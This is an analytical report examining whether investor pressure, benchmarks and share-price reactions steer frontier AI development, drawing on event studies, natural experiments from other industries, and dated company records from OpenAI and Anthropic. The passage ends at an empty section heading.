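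FrontierCode still allows some of the choices described earlier. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, but reports each model's best score across reasoning settings. The company also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in what the benchmark measures. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page carries the label "Not enough info". Cognition has opened the evaluation to all model developers, who can use a good score to advertise, though they would at least be advertising something customers need.

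*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how a benchmark might redirect effort. It adapts an economic model of the multitask problem, the tendency of people paid for several tasks to neglect those whose results are hard to measure. In the simplest case, the developer's effort on an ability is a = Av/C, where v is the ability's weight in the score, A is the gain per unit of effort and C reflects how quickly the cost of effort rises. If two abilities have the same weight and gain, but C is four times as high for one of them, that ability gets a quarter as much effort as the other. The formula does not include an ability's usefulness to the public, so usefulness does not affect how much effort the ability gets.

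The benchmark's designer can correct for this by choosing the weights. In the model, the best weight for a single ability is v = w × x/(x + rs), where w is the ability's value to society, x is how easily developers can improve it, s is the noise in its measurement and r is the developer's dislike of risk. A valuable ability should count for less if its score is mostly luck, because developers would bear a risk and gain little from their effort. This result is theoretical and assumes that developers want higher scores. Haupt and colleagues did not observe how any company divided its work.

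### Selective reporting and changed priorities

Publishing the best of 27 versions changes a ranking and may decide which nearly finished model people get. To show that benchmarks changed a developer's priorities, an auditor would need evidence that the developer started, dropped or delayed work on some ability because of a score. The audits of Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench used votes, test problems and model answers, which contain no such evidence. Meta's special Llama 4 entry is the closest to such evidence, but it was one version of a model that Meta was already building.

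OpenAI acknowledges in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities, but it gives no example. This could happen without any pressure from investors, because researchers need some way to tell whether a change has improved a model, and they would use benchmarks for this even if nobody outside the company saw the results.

Developers' priorities can also shape benchmarks. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, Cognition created FrontierCode, and Google's researchers created *Humanity's First Exam*. Companies are likely to measure abilities they already plan to improve, so a benchmark may appear just before rapid progress without having caused it.

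A comparison over time could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could choose two abilities improving at the same rate and about equally important to customers, then wait until one of them got a popular benchmark. If developers had shifted effort towards that ability, it should start to improve faster, including on questions the developers had never seen. Improvement only on the published questions would suggest contamination or narrow tuning. *Humanity's First Exam* would suit part of this test because Google released 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private. Researchers could then look for investors' influence by checking whether developers about to raise money responded more strongly than Google DeepMind, which has no funding round to prepare for.

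## Market data: how investors respond to AI model releases

A launch video or benchmark score can influence AI development through investors only if it changes their expectations. Researchers can use event studies of share prices to check whether it does, because traders act within minutes on news that matters to them.

### The Bard error as an event study

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. An advertisement showed Bard claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

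Some of that fall probably had nothing to do with Bard, because the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.1% on the same day. Suppose that over the previous year Alphabet's shares had usually moved 1.1% for every 1% move in the index. The calculation is then:

- Expected return: 1.1 × −1.1% = −1.2%
- Actual return: −7.7%
- Abnormal return: −7.7% − (−1.2%) = −6.5%

Researchers then compare the abnormal return with abnormal returns on ordinary days. If Alphabet's were usually within 2% of zero, chance probably wouldn't explain a return of −6.5%.

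Researchers also have to choose a window, the number of days to count. Alphabet fell another 4.4% on 9 February while the index fell 0.9%, which adds an abnormal return of −3.4% and brings the two-day total to −9.9%. A longer window includes late reactions from investors, but also more unrelated news.

Even the one-day window contained other news. The day before Alphabet's shares fell, Microsoft had demonstrated a version of the Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and Google held its own AI event in Paris on the day of the fall. Investors may have worried more about Google losing search business to Microsoft than about one wrong answer in an advertisement. By mid-May, after Google had shown new AI products at its developer conference, Alphabet's shares were above their level before the fall. The episode fits the idea that investors respond to demonstrations, but one event isn't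 enough to isolate the effect of the error.

Estimates of how a stock responds to news also depend on the index it is compared with. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD will rise too. A researcher who uses that index will expect too high a return from Intel and so overestimate its loss.

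### Adding ".com" to a company's name

The clearest evidence that investors can respond to appearance alone comes from the internet boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that changed to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999, mostly by adding ".com". The companies' shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% on average over the ten days around the announcement of the new name.

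The gains from a new name were similar for companies that did much of their business online and companies that did very little, which is hard to explain if investors were responding to a real change of business. The researchers also found no sign that prices fell back soon afterwards. A later study by Cooper, Rau and other colleagues found that companies gained from removing ".com" from their names after the crash.

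Many of these companies were small, and investors were trading their shares during an extraordinary boom. The study therefore shows that display can move prices even when it carries almost no information, but it does not show that this usually happens in AI.

### Releases by leading developers and by others

Researchers can average over many events to reduce the influence of coincidences. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examines 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and 36 by other developers, from March 2024 to early 2026. Three of the five leading developers had no publicly traded shares at the time, so the study looks for effects across the whole US stock market.

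The researchers built a weekly index of growth in AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. They then estimated how closely each company's shares had followed this index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the wider market. They sorted the companies into five groups of about 680 and calculated the spread, which is the return from buying the group most exposed to AI use and betting against the least exposed.

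The table gives the average spread from the day of a release to five trading days later. The t-statistic in brackets is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 or more.

| Adjustment for expected returns | 29 releases by leading developers | 36 releases by others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Wider market | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
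| Three factors | 0.73% (1.37) | 0.43% (1.37) |
| Five factors | 0.75% (1.39) | 0.24% (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

The factors allow for the way shares in similar companies, such as small ones, tend to rise and fall together. Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well.

The unadjusted figure for leading developers overstates the effect of the releases. Over the whole period, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by an average of 0.60% a week, so we would expect a gap of about 0.7% over six days even if releases had no special effect. With the fullest adjustment, the estimate is 0.93%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1% to 1.9%. Investors probably do respond to these releases, but the evidence is weaker than the first row suggests.

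The study also doesn't establish that investors respond more to leading developers than to others. The estimates for leading developers are larger in every row, but the unadjusted difference is only 0.75 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.65 points if the two sets of releases are independent. The spread also began to widen before the leading developers' releases, which could mean that news leaked or that these shares were already rising.

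The ranking of companies by exposure is odd. AppLovin, which makes advertising software, had the highest average exposure in the S&P 500, while AMD, which makes AI chips, had one of the lowest. Each estimate uses only 13 weekly observations, so some of the ranking must be due to chance.

An earlier study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang measured exposure more directly, by rating how much of each company's work generative AI could affect. Borri and colleagues report that the most exposed companies gained about 5% relative to the least exposed after ChatGPT's release. Investors could try ChatGPT themselves, so this is better evidence about public releases than about staged demonstrations. Most releases also combine a demonstration with prices, benchmark scores and a usable product, and none of these studies can show which part investors responded to.

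### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Which companies lose value after a release can suggest what investors learned from it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese models that were both close to the best available at release.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, charging $2.19 per million output tokens (the pieces of text that models process), compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after early adoption figures and outside analyses circulated. An event study with a two-day window starting at the release would have missed this reaction.

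Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and investors reacted almost immediately. The model's output cost $15 per million tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that the saving on a typical task was smaller.

| Price change | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
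| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | no data | −35.1% |

These are raw price changes, not abnormal returns. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga does not try to isolate the effect of either model, and warns that the falls can't be treated as upper limits on those effects, because other news may have offset part of the reaction.

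If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as far as the S&P 500, their expected return was −3.0% in both windows, leaving an abnormal return of −14.0% after DeepSeek R1 and −1.6% after Kimi K3. This rough adjustment may subtract too much, because Nvidia is a large part of the index and the releases may have caused some of the index's fall.

Taboga thinks R1 changed expectations about costs. If a developer could train an excellent model for a few million dollars, the industry might need far fewer chips. Kimi K3 offered no such saving but added another strong competitor, so Chinese developers selling similar models lost the most. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, lost only 0.7% and 1.3%.

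If this is right, investors were thinking about costs and competition, not just rewarding an impressive display. But their information about costs came largely from DeepSeek, and later analyses questioned its figures. The feared drop in demand for chips did not happen. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

The Kimi K3 release also provides a little evidence on whether investor expectations help AI developers raise money. Within days of the release, Moonshot was reportedly planning to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue. The release may have made that valuation possible, or Moonshot may have timed the release to suit a listing it had already planned.

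### Government bonds

Investors' expectations about AI might also affect interest rates. In theory, people who expect AI to make them much richer, or to cause a catastrophe, have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds instead fell around the releases of a set of AI models, most of them closed (meaning that their developers keep the weights private).

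*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds more open-weight models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between November 2022 and August 2025. It follows yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. The 30-year yield fell by 17.6 basis points, or 0.176 percentage points, around closed releases (p = 0.01) and rose by 12.8 basis points around open releases (p = 0.06). The p-value is the probability of a movement at least this large if the releases made no difference. The two effects roughly cancel out when Björkegren combines all the releases.

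The timing makes it hard to attribute these changes to the releases. By the day before a closed release, the yield had already fallen by 12.2 basis points, more than two-thirds of the total. Rumours may explain part of that. The windows also overlap. Together they contain 1,457 trading days, but the period had only about 700, so an average day falls within about two windows. Björkegren's statistical model separates the overlapping effects on the assumption that they add up. The difference between open and closed releases persists in several other checks, including one with a shorter window, where it is smaller.

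Björkegren found no clear difference in how bond yields moved after releases of strong and weak models, as measured by Chatbot Arena scores. Those scores have flaws, but if bond investors were responding to the capabilities demonstrated, the strongest models should have moved yields the most. The effects on technology companies' shares were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

### Safety news

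There appears to be no published event study of how investors in frontier AI developers respond to safety news, such as a new safeguard or a dangerous failure. The closest studies are about companies that use AI, or AI companies in general.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average abnormal return of −21.04% for five US companies after AI incidents and estimated a three-day loss of 0.13% for the wider financial industry. With only five companies, one very bad case could account for most of the average. Banks that use AI may also differ greatly from the developers that train it.

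*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. This suggests that investors pay attention to some incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to US regulators. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information. The filing rules require companies to report what matters to investors, and harms to other people may never cost the company anything. The paper does not compare the incidents with share returns, leaving that to future work.

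Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, analysed 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to see whether companies' sensitivity to different kinds of AI-risk news was related to their returns. Only the misinformation category showed a reliable relationship, and the peaks in that category mostly reflected policy news, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen could not test the system safety and failures category because the articles produced no usable measure for it.

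The gap exists partly because OpenAI is still private and Anthropic listed only recently. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a delay to its next model at the end of November 2026, but one movement in a newly listed share is very weak evidence.

Event studies also can't directly measure the value of a safeguard that prevents an accident, because a prevented accident has no date. Researchers could instead estimate that value from how much companies lost after accidents that did happen. If an accident would cut a company's value by 10%, a safeguard that lowers its yearly probability from 3% to 1% is worth about 0.2% of the company's value each year. This estimate would leave out harms to other people that investors don't expect the company to pay for.

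### What share prices leave out

These studies test whether demonstrations and releases change investors' expectations. Share prices don't show which projects a company started, delayed or dropped, so the studies don't test whether developers then change their plans.

Google's managers had reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, two months before Alphabet's shares fell after the Bard error. The fall may have added urgency to the great effort Google then put into catching up with ChatGPT, but it can't have started that effort.

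OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, about six months after investors reacted to DeepSeek R1. Taboga treats the release as part of a wider response by US companies to competition from open models. The release could be a change of course, but OpenAI had no publicly traded shares to protect, and wanting to keep customers who might switch to free models would explain it just as well.

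## Natural experiments and models: whether financing changes what firms invent

The best causal studies of whether investors change what companies invent come from other industries. Frontier AI developers are too few and too new for economists to compare similar ones that had different funding. Software, electronics and medicine have thousands of companies and decades of records, including occasional cases where a company's funding changed for reasons unrelated to its research.

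### Companies that go public

Companies often go public after a breakthrough, and breakthroughs seldom come in a row, so if their later inventions are less original, the sale of shares may not be the cause. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) addresses this problem by comparing companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew and stayed private. The sample in the paper's 2011 draft had 1,488 companies that went public and 323 that withdrew. All of them held patents and had filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003.

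Stronger companies may still be more likely to complete their offerings, so Bernstein used swings in the Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies. In the two months after filing, the index rose an average of 3% for companies that went public and fell an average of 6% for those that withdrew. A company can't wait indefinitely for a better market, because its filing eventually expires and it can't raise money privately in the meantime. Share prices over those two months should have little effect on five years of research, except by influencing whether the company goes public.

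The draft explains the method with three types of company. The table below illustrates them with invented numbers, assuming that the types are equally common, that the market is as likely to rise as to fall, and that going public lowers the quality of later patents by 2 points.

| Type of company | Market rises | Market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (quality 12) | Goes public: 10 | Goes public: 10 |
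| Middling (quality 10) | Goes public: 8 | Withdraws: 10 |
| Weak (quality 8) | Withdraws: 8 | Withdraws: 8 |
| Average | 8.67 | 9.33 |

Comparing the two columns shows that going public lowers patent quality by 2 points. When the market rises, average quality is 0.67 points lower and a third more of the companies go public, and dividing 0.67 by one-third gives 2. Directly comparing the companies that went public, which average 9.33, with those that withdrew, which average 8.67, wrongly suggests that going public improves patents.

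Bernstein measured the quality of a company's patents by how often later patents cited them, compared with other patents of the same year and technology. Going public reduced this measure by about 40% over five years but did not change the number of patents. As a check, Bernstein found that Nasdaq swings outside the two months after filing, when they could not affect the decision to go public, did not predict later patent quality.

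Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%, according to Andrews (2013), who described the research for Stanford's business school. The companies also bought more technology. Acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios in the five years after the IPO and were better than those they developed themselves. In another study, described in *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), companies introduced more innovations after going public, but less groundbreaking ones.

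One possible reason for the decline is that managers who fear for their jobs choose standard projects that are easier to explain to shareholders, which is close to the claim about AI developers. Consistent with this, Bernstein found a smaller decline at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from investors. But inventors may also try less hard once they are rich and own a smaller share of whatever they invent next, an explanation Bernstein could not rule out in the draft. And a company with new money may sensibly turn to selling what it has already invented.

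The study also leaves out what happens before an IPO. Bernstein points out in *IPOs and Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) that the prospect of going public may encourage people to start innovative companies.

The 40% figure is a poor forecast for Anthropic. It describes companies like the middling ones in the table, whose decision to go public depended on the market, whereas Anthropic might have gone public in almost any market. Anthropic's founders also keep voting control, which should weaken the effect if pressure on managers is the cause. And Anthropic was already selling shares to private investors every few months, so going public changed its dependence on investors less than it would have for a company that rarely raised money. The departures and acquisitions are easier to look for than a change in patent quality, because AI developers keep much of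 their research secret.

### Start-ups funded in a boom

Plentiful venture capital, by contrast, seems to push research towards novelty. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) follows 12,285 American start-ups first funded between 1985 and 2004, and compares quarters when investors funded many start-ups with quarters when they funded few.

| Start-ups first funded in | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
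|---|---|---|
| Failed by the end of 2010 | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the first three years, if they went public | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent, if they went public | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Start-ups funded in booms failed more often, but their successes were larger, as one would expect if investors were taking bigger risks. Carelessness alone should not have made the successes larger. Multiplying the share of start-ups that went public by their average value gives about $38 million for every start-up funded in an active quarter and $26 million for every one funded in a less active quarter. This rough estimate leaves out acquisitions and the larger amounts that companies funded in booms had raised. Companies funded in booms were still worth more when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared companies that went public in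 the same year, so high share prices at the time of the IPO don't explain the difference.

A promising new technology could attract money and also be risky, in which case the money would not have caused the risk-taking. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amounts that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds buy established companies, often in old industries, so their fundraising should have little to do with the prospects of new start-ups. But pension funds and university endowments tend to set one overall budget for private companies, so buyout and venture funds receive more money at the same time. The increases in venture funding that were linked to earlier buyout fundraising led to even more failures and larger successes. This result would be misleading if another factor, such as a long period of low interest rates, had helped buyout funds and also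 made venture investors bolder two years later.

The same investors also changed what they funded as money became more plentiful. The larger successes came mainly from experienced investors, while novices' successes were about the same size in booms as at other times. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that investors experiment more when they expect others to fund a start-up's next round.

This is good evidence that the supply of money can steer a field by changing which companies investors choose. It also means that investors didn't necessarily choose badly when nine of the 14 leading AI startups that S&P Global re-examined stalled, because bold choices would also produce many failures.

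The result is harder to apply to a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI. The average first funding in the study was $5.5 million, and Anthropic's round of May 2026 was nearly 12,000 times as large. An investor can afford to lose most of its small investments if one of them succeeds on the scale of Google, but has much less freedom to experiment when a single investment takes billions of dollars. The study fits new AI laboratories better, because their investors are still choosing between untested ideas.

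### Cancer drugs and the wait for proof

Neither study measures how long investors had to wait for evidence that an invention worked. Cancer research offers a way to measure this wait. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, so a trial takes longer when the patients would have lived for many years without the drug.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) illustrates this with two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for the first, which tested a drug for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. It followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second, which tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

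The researchers then matched a registry of trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. Nearly 12,000 trials accepted patients whose cancer had spread, about 6,000 accepted patients whose cancer had not, and only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a five-year survival rate that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients.

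Society also prefers quick results, so some drop in research is reasonable. Budish and colleagues argue that companies have two extra reasons to avoid delay. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file before trials begin, so a long trial uses up years in which they could charge high prices. Managers or investors may also be more impatient than society.

Their model shows how the two reasons combine. Suppose each year of a drug's use is worth a fraction δ of the year before, because people discount the future and a better drug may appear. If the trial takes t years, the share of the drug's lifetime value that falls under the patent is 1 − δ^(20 − t). If δ is 0.95, the share is 58% for a three-year trial and 10% for an 18-year trial. If the company also discounts each year by a further 5%, the shares that count in its decision fall to 36% and 4%. The company's impatience therefore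 raises the advantage of the drug with the shorter trial from about sixfold to nearly tenfold.

### What early indicators did for research

Early-stage cancer might get less research because it is scientifically harder to treat or because patients will pay less for the drugs. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations using leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and lymph system. Regulators often approve drugs for these diseases based on surrogate endpoints, early indicators such as blood-cell counts that can show whether a treatment is working long before survival times are known. In the researchers' data, regulators had used surrogate endpoints to approve 92% of the drugs for these cancers, compared with 53% of the drugs for other cancers.

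Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. The number of trials usually falls as survival rises, but it did not among blood cancers. For cancers that kill quickly, where an early indicator saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. This makes it unlikely that blood cancers are simply easier to study, though it doesn't rule out a scientific advantage limited to the slower ones.

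The comparison shows that firms and other funders do more research when proof comes faster, but a funder acting only for the public good would also do more if trials were quicker. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private funding. When five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Long waits deterred both kinds of funder, but companies more. Of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted over 20 years, essentially all were publicly funded.

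The researchers did not know who had funded about half of the trials. Public funders may also choose work that companies neglect, which would make the gap larger than a difference in patience alone would. The study also can't separate the effect of impatience from that of patents.

Research on prevention shows the same pattern. US regulators had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer. Four of them, including the cervical cancer vaccines, relied on early indicators. Those vaccines only had to prevent infection with the virus that causes the disease. The other two, including the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, relied mainly on publicly funded trials. No company had used its own money to develop one that required waiting to see whether people got cancer.

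Budish and colleagues estimated the loss from slow proof by comparing how much survival improved between 1973 and 2003 for blood cancers and for other cancers. If other cancers had improved as much as blood cancers, about 13 more in every 100 patients would have survived for five years. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that is about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year (95% confidence interval: $7 billion to $172 billion). The estimate includes all the gains that faster proof might have brought, so it does not isolate the loss caused by companies' impatience.

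Early indicators can also mislead. Levels of a protein called PSA rise with prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers PSA may not help anyone live longer. AI benchmarks carry the same risk, since they also stand in for results that would take longer to observe in ordinary use. The cancer evidence suggests that a widely accepted benchmark would draw research towards whatever it measures.

Part of the drug result probably doesn't apply to frontier AI, because patents matter much less to companies that release new models every few months. Investors' impatience could still matter, but only where projects differ greatly in how long they take to show results. Investors would have little reason to prefer a product feature that takes three months over one that takes six. A closer parallel to the two prostate trials is a coding feature that customers can try in three months and a study of whether a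 safeguard still works after five years of new models. AI also becomes outdated quickly, so delay harms society as well as investors, and a preference for quick projects is not always a mistake.

Safety work resembles cancer prevention in this respect, but a prevention trial eventually produces a count of cancers. When results stay hard to measure no matter how long people wait, the multitask problem is another reason the work may be neglected.

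Companies may leave it to others to find good early indicators. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Drug companies then used these measures to win approval for new heart drugs much sooner. A single company would have had little reason to pay for the study because its rivals could have used the results too.

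### A model of the AI investment race

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models the AI investment boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published the paper. In the model, companies spend partly to create value and, as a result of the contest, partly to take business from each other.

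A much simpler contest shows why this leads to excess. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If both spend $20 billion, each has an expected profit of $30 billion. If one raises its spending to $25 billion, its chance rises to 56% and its expected profit to $30.6 billion. The other has the same reason to spend more, so both end up spending $25 billion. The extra $10 billion they spend between them leaves their chances equal and lowers each company's expected profit to $25 billion.

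The BIS model adds borrowing and circular financing, in which companies take stakes in their customers, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. It also assumes that AI hardware has few other uses, so companies forced to sell it in a crash will get low prices. Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's values from company accounts and disclosed deals. The assumption about debt fits recent trends, since BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) expected companies to fund more of their AI investment with debt and less from cash flow.

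Under cautious assumptions, the model puts investment about 50% above the level that would be best for society. If lower prices bring in few extra customers, investment reaches about three times that level. The race to commit money early also makes a crash more likely, and larger booms end in worse crashes. According to Fortune (2026), an earlier BIS report that used similar methods found that the industry's total gains after costs shrink as competition pushes spending up, and could become negative if things go badly.

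The 50% is a model's estimate, not a measurement of wasted chips. It depends heavily on the assumption that a few companies will take most of the market. If customers can switch easily between similar AI models, winning the race may be worth less than the model assumes. Inventors also usually keep only part of the value they create, which would normally lead to too little investment. Budish and colleagues cite estimates of 2% to 20% for drug companies. If AI brought similarly large benefits to people who don't pay for it, the best level of investment would be higher.

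The BIS estimate concerns only how much companies invest, so it is not evidence that financing steers what they invent. A crash could still change the direction of research. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that investors chose less experimental start-ups when money was scarce, so the end of the boom might hurt untested approaches to AI more than products that already sell.

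## Company records: release decisions under investor pressure

Frontier AI developers rarely publish the memos that record managers' decisions about what to train or release. Outsiders have to rely on regulatory filings, executives' statements and reporters' anonymous sources, and most of the people supplying this information have something to gain. But the material is usually dated, and the dates can rule out some explanations even if nobody is being candid.

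### A biology exam for OpenAI, 2022

In mid-2022 Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for university credit, without training it specifically for the questions. Gates had co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and was still advising Microsoft. In *The Age of AI Has Begun* (2023), he recalls that he chose biology because the exam tests critical thinking as well as facts, and that he expected the work to take two or three years. By September OpenAI could show him a model that answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. It also answered six open-ended questions, and an outside expert gave it a 5, the top grade.

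OpenAI had apparently adopted a backer's test as a target within weeks. But it has said that GPT-4, its new model at the time, finished training in August 2022. Planning and training a model on that scale each take months, so a request made in the middle of the year came too late to affect much of the training. The challenge more likely influenced what OpenAI tested in the last few weeks and what it chose to show. When the company launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it featured exam results prominently, including a 5 in biology, and said it had not trained the model specifically for the exams. A record of staff adding biology material after the meeting with Gates would be much better evidence that the challenge steered development, but Gates mentions nothing like that in his account.

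### OpenAI's "code red", 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, a phrase Google's managers had reportedly used about ChatGPT three years earlier. The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was postponing work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, so that staff could concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better suited to each user. The Journal later reported that OpenAI would also pause side projects such as Sora, its video generator, for eight weeks.

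Unlike the biology exam, this clearly changed the order of the company's projects, so it counts as steering. It is harder to tell whether competitors or investors caused the change. Altman's stated concern was competition, and Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. OpenAI also depended heavily on investors, who valued it partly on the size of its audience. But putting off advertising meant putting off revenue, which managers trying to improve their next financial results would be unlikely to choose. Competition for users is the better explanation, though investors would also have wanted OpenAI to gain users.

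OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week. Her claim about development time must be true, because nobody could have built such a model in the ten days after the code red. Altman said the same day that Gemini 3 had done less damage than he had feared. By mid-January OpenAI was announcing advertising tests, so at least one of the postponed projects was delayed by only weeks.

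### Anthropic changes its pause commitment, February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place before it trains or releases more dangerous models. The original 2023 version committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

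Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that, under Anthropic's new policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already create much of the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, must both explicitly approve the risk report.

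Kaplan gave competition as the reason for the change, and the public record doesn't contradict him. Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round earlier that month, so it did not need the change to get that money. But it still needed more, and a promise to stop work is awkward for a company that may soon have to list its risks for shareholders. That same month, however, Anthropic refused a demand from one customer, the US government, to use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic's managers therefore did not always give way to commercial pressure.

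The promise–requirement cycle may help explain why Anthropic could drop its pause commitment so easily. Safety researchers and some employees had relied on it, but there was no sponsor who had paid for a pause and could demand one.

### A call to slow down, and talk of a launch

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, had just resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The analyst Gil Luria doubted that investors would mind such calls, because neither company was offering to stop training models or to stop buying computing power (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Anthropic had made $517 billion of computing commitments in the 11 months to August.

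Within a week, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The report, which The Straits Times printed as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), relied on three unnamed people. Astra had about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expenses company, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Some investors were therefore reconsidering whether Anthropic still led the market. Anthropic was evaluating the new model's safety as part of its deliberations.

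This is unusually direct evidence that a developer discussed a release while investors were watching for one. It does not separate investor pressure from customer pressure, because the investors were reacting to customers who had switched. Investors also wanted different things, and pleasing all of them would have meant launching an expensive model while spending less. Some told Reuters that Astra was no great threat, and rising interest rates were making others care more about when Anthropic would become reliably profitable.

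The reported plan was more consistent with the essay than it looks. Amodei had asked for an industry-wide slowdown, and a company can want that while keeping pace with its rivals until it happens. Releasing a finished model also does less to advance the technology than training a new one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, according to its own announcement. Reuters had not named the model under discussion. If it was Fable 5.2, the share sale may have affected when customers got it, but a changed release date doesn't count as steering development unless other work was moved to make room for it.

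### The October filing on safety and profit

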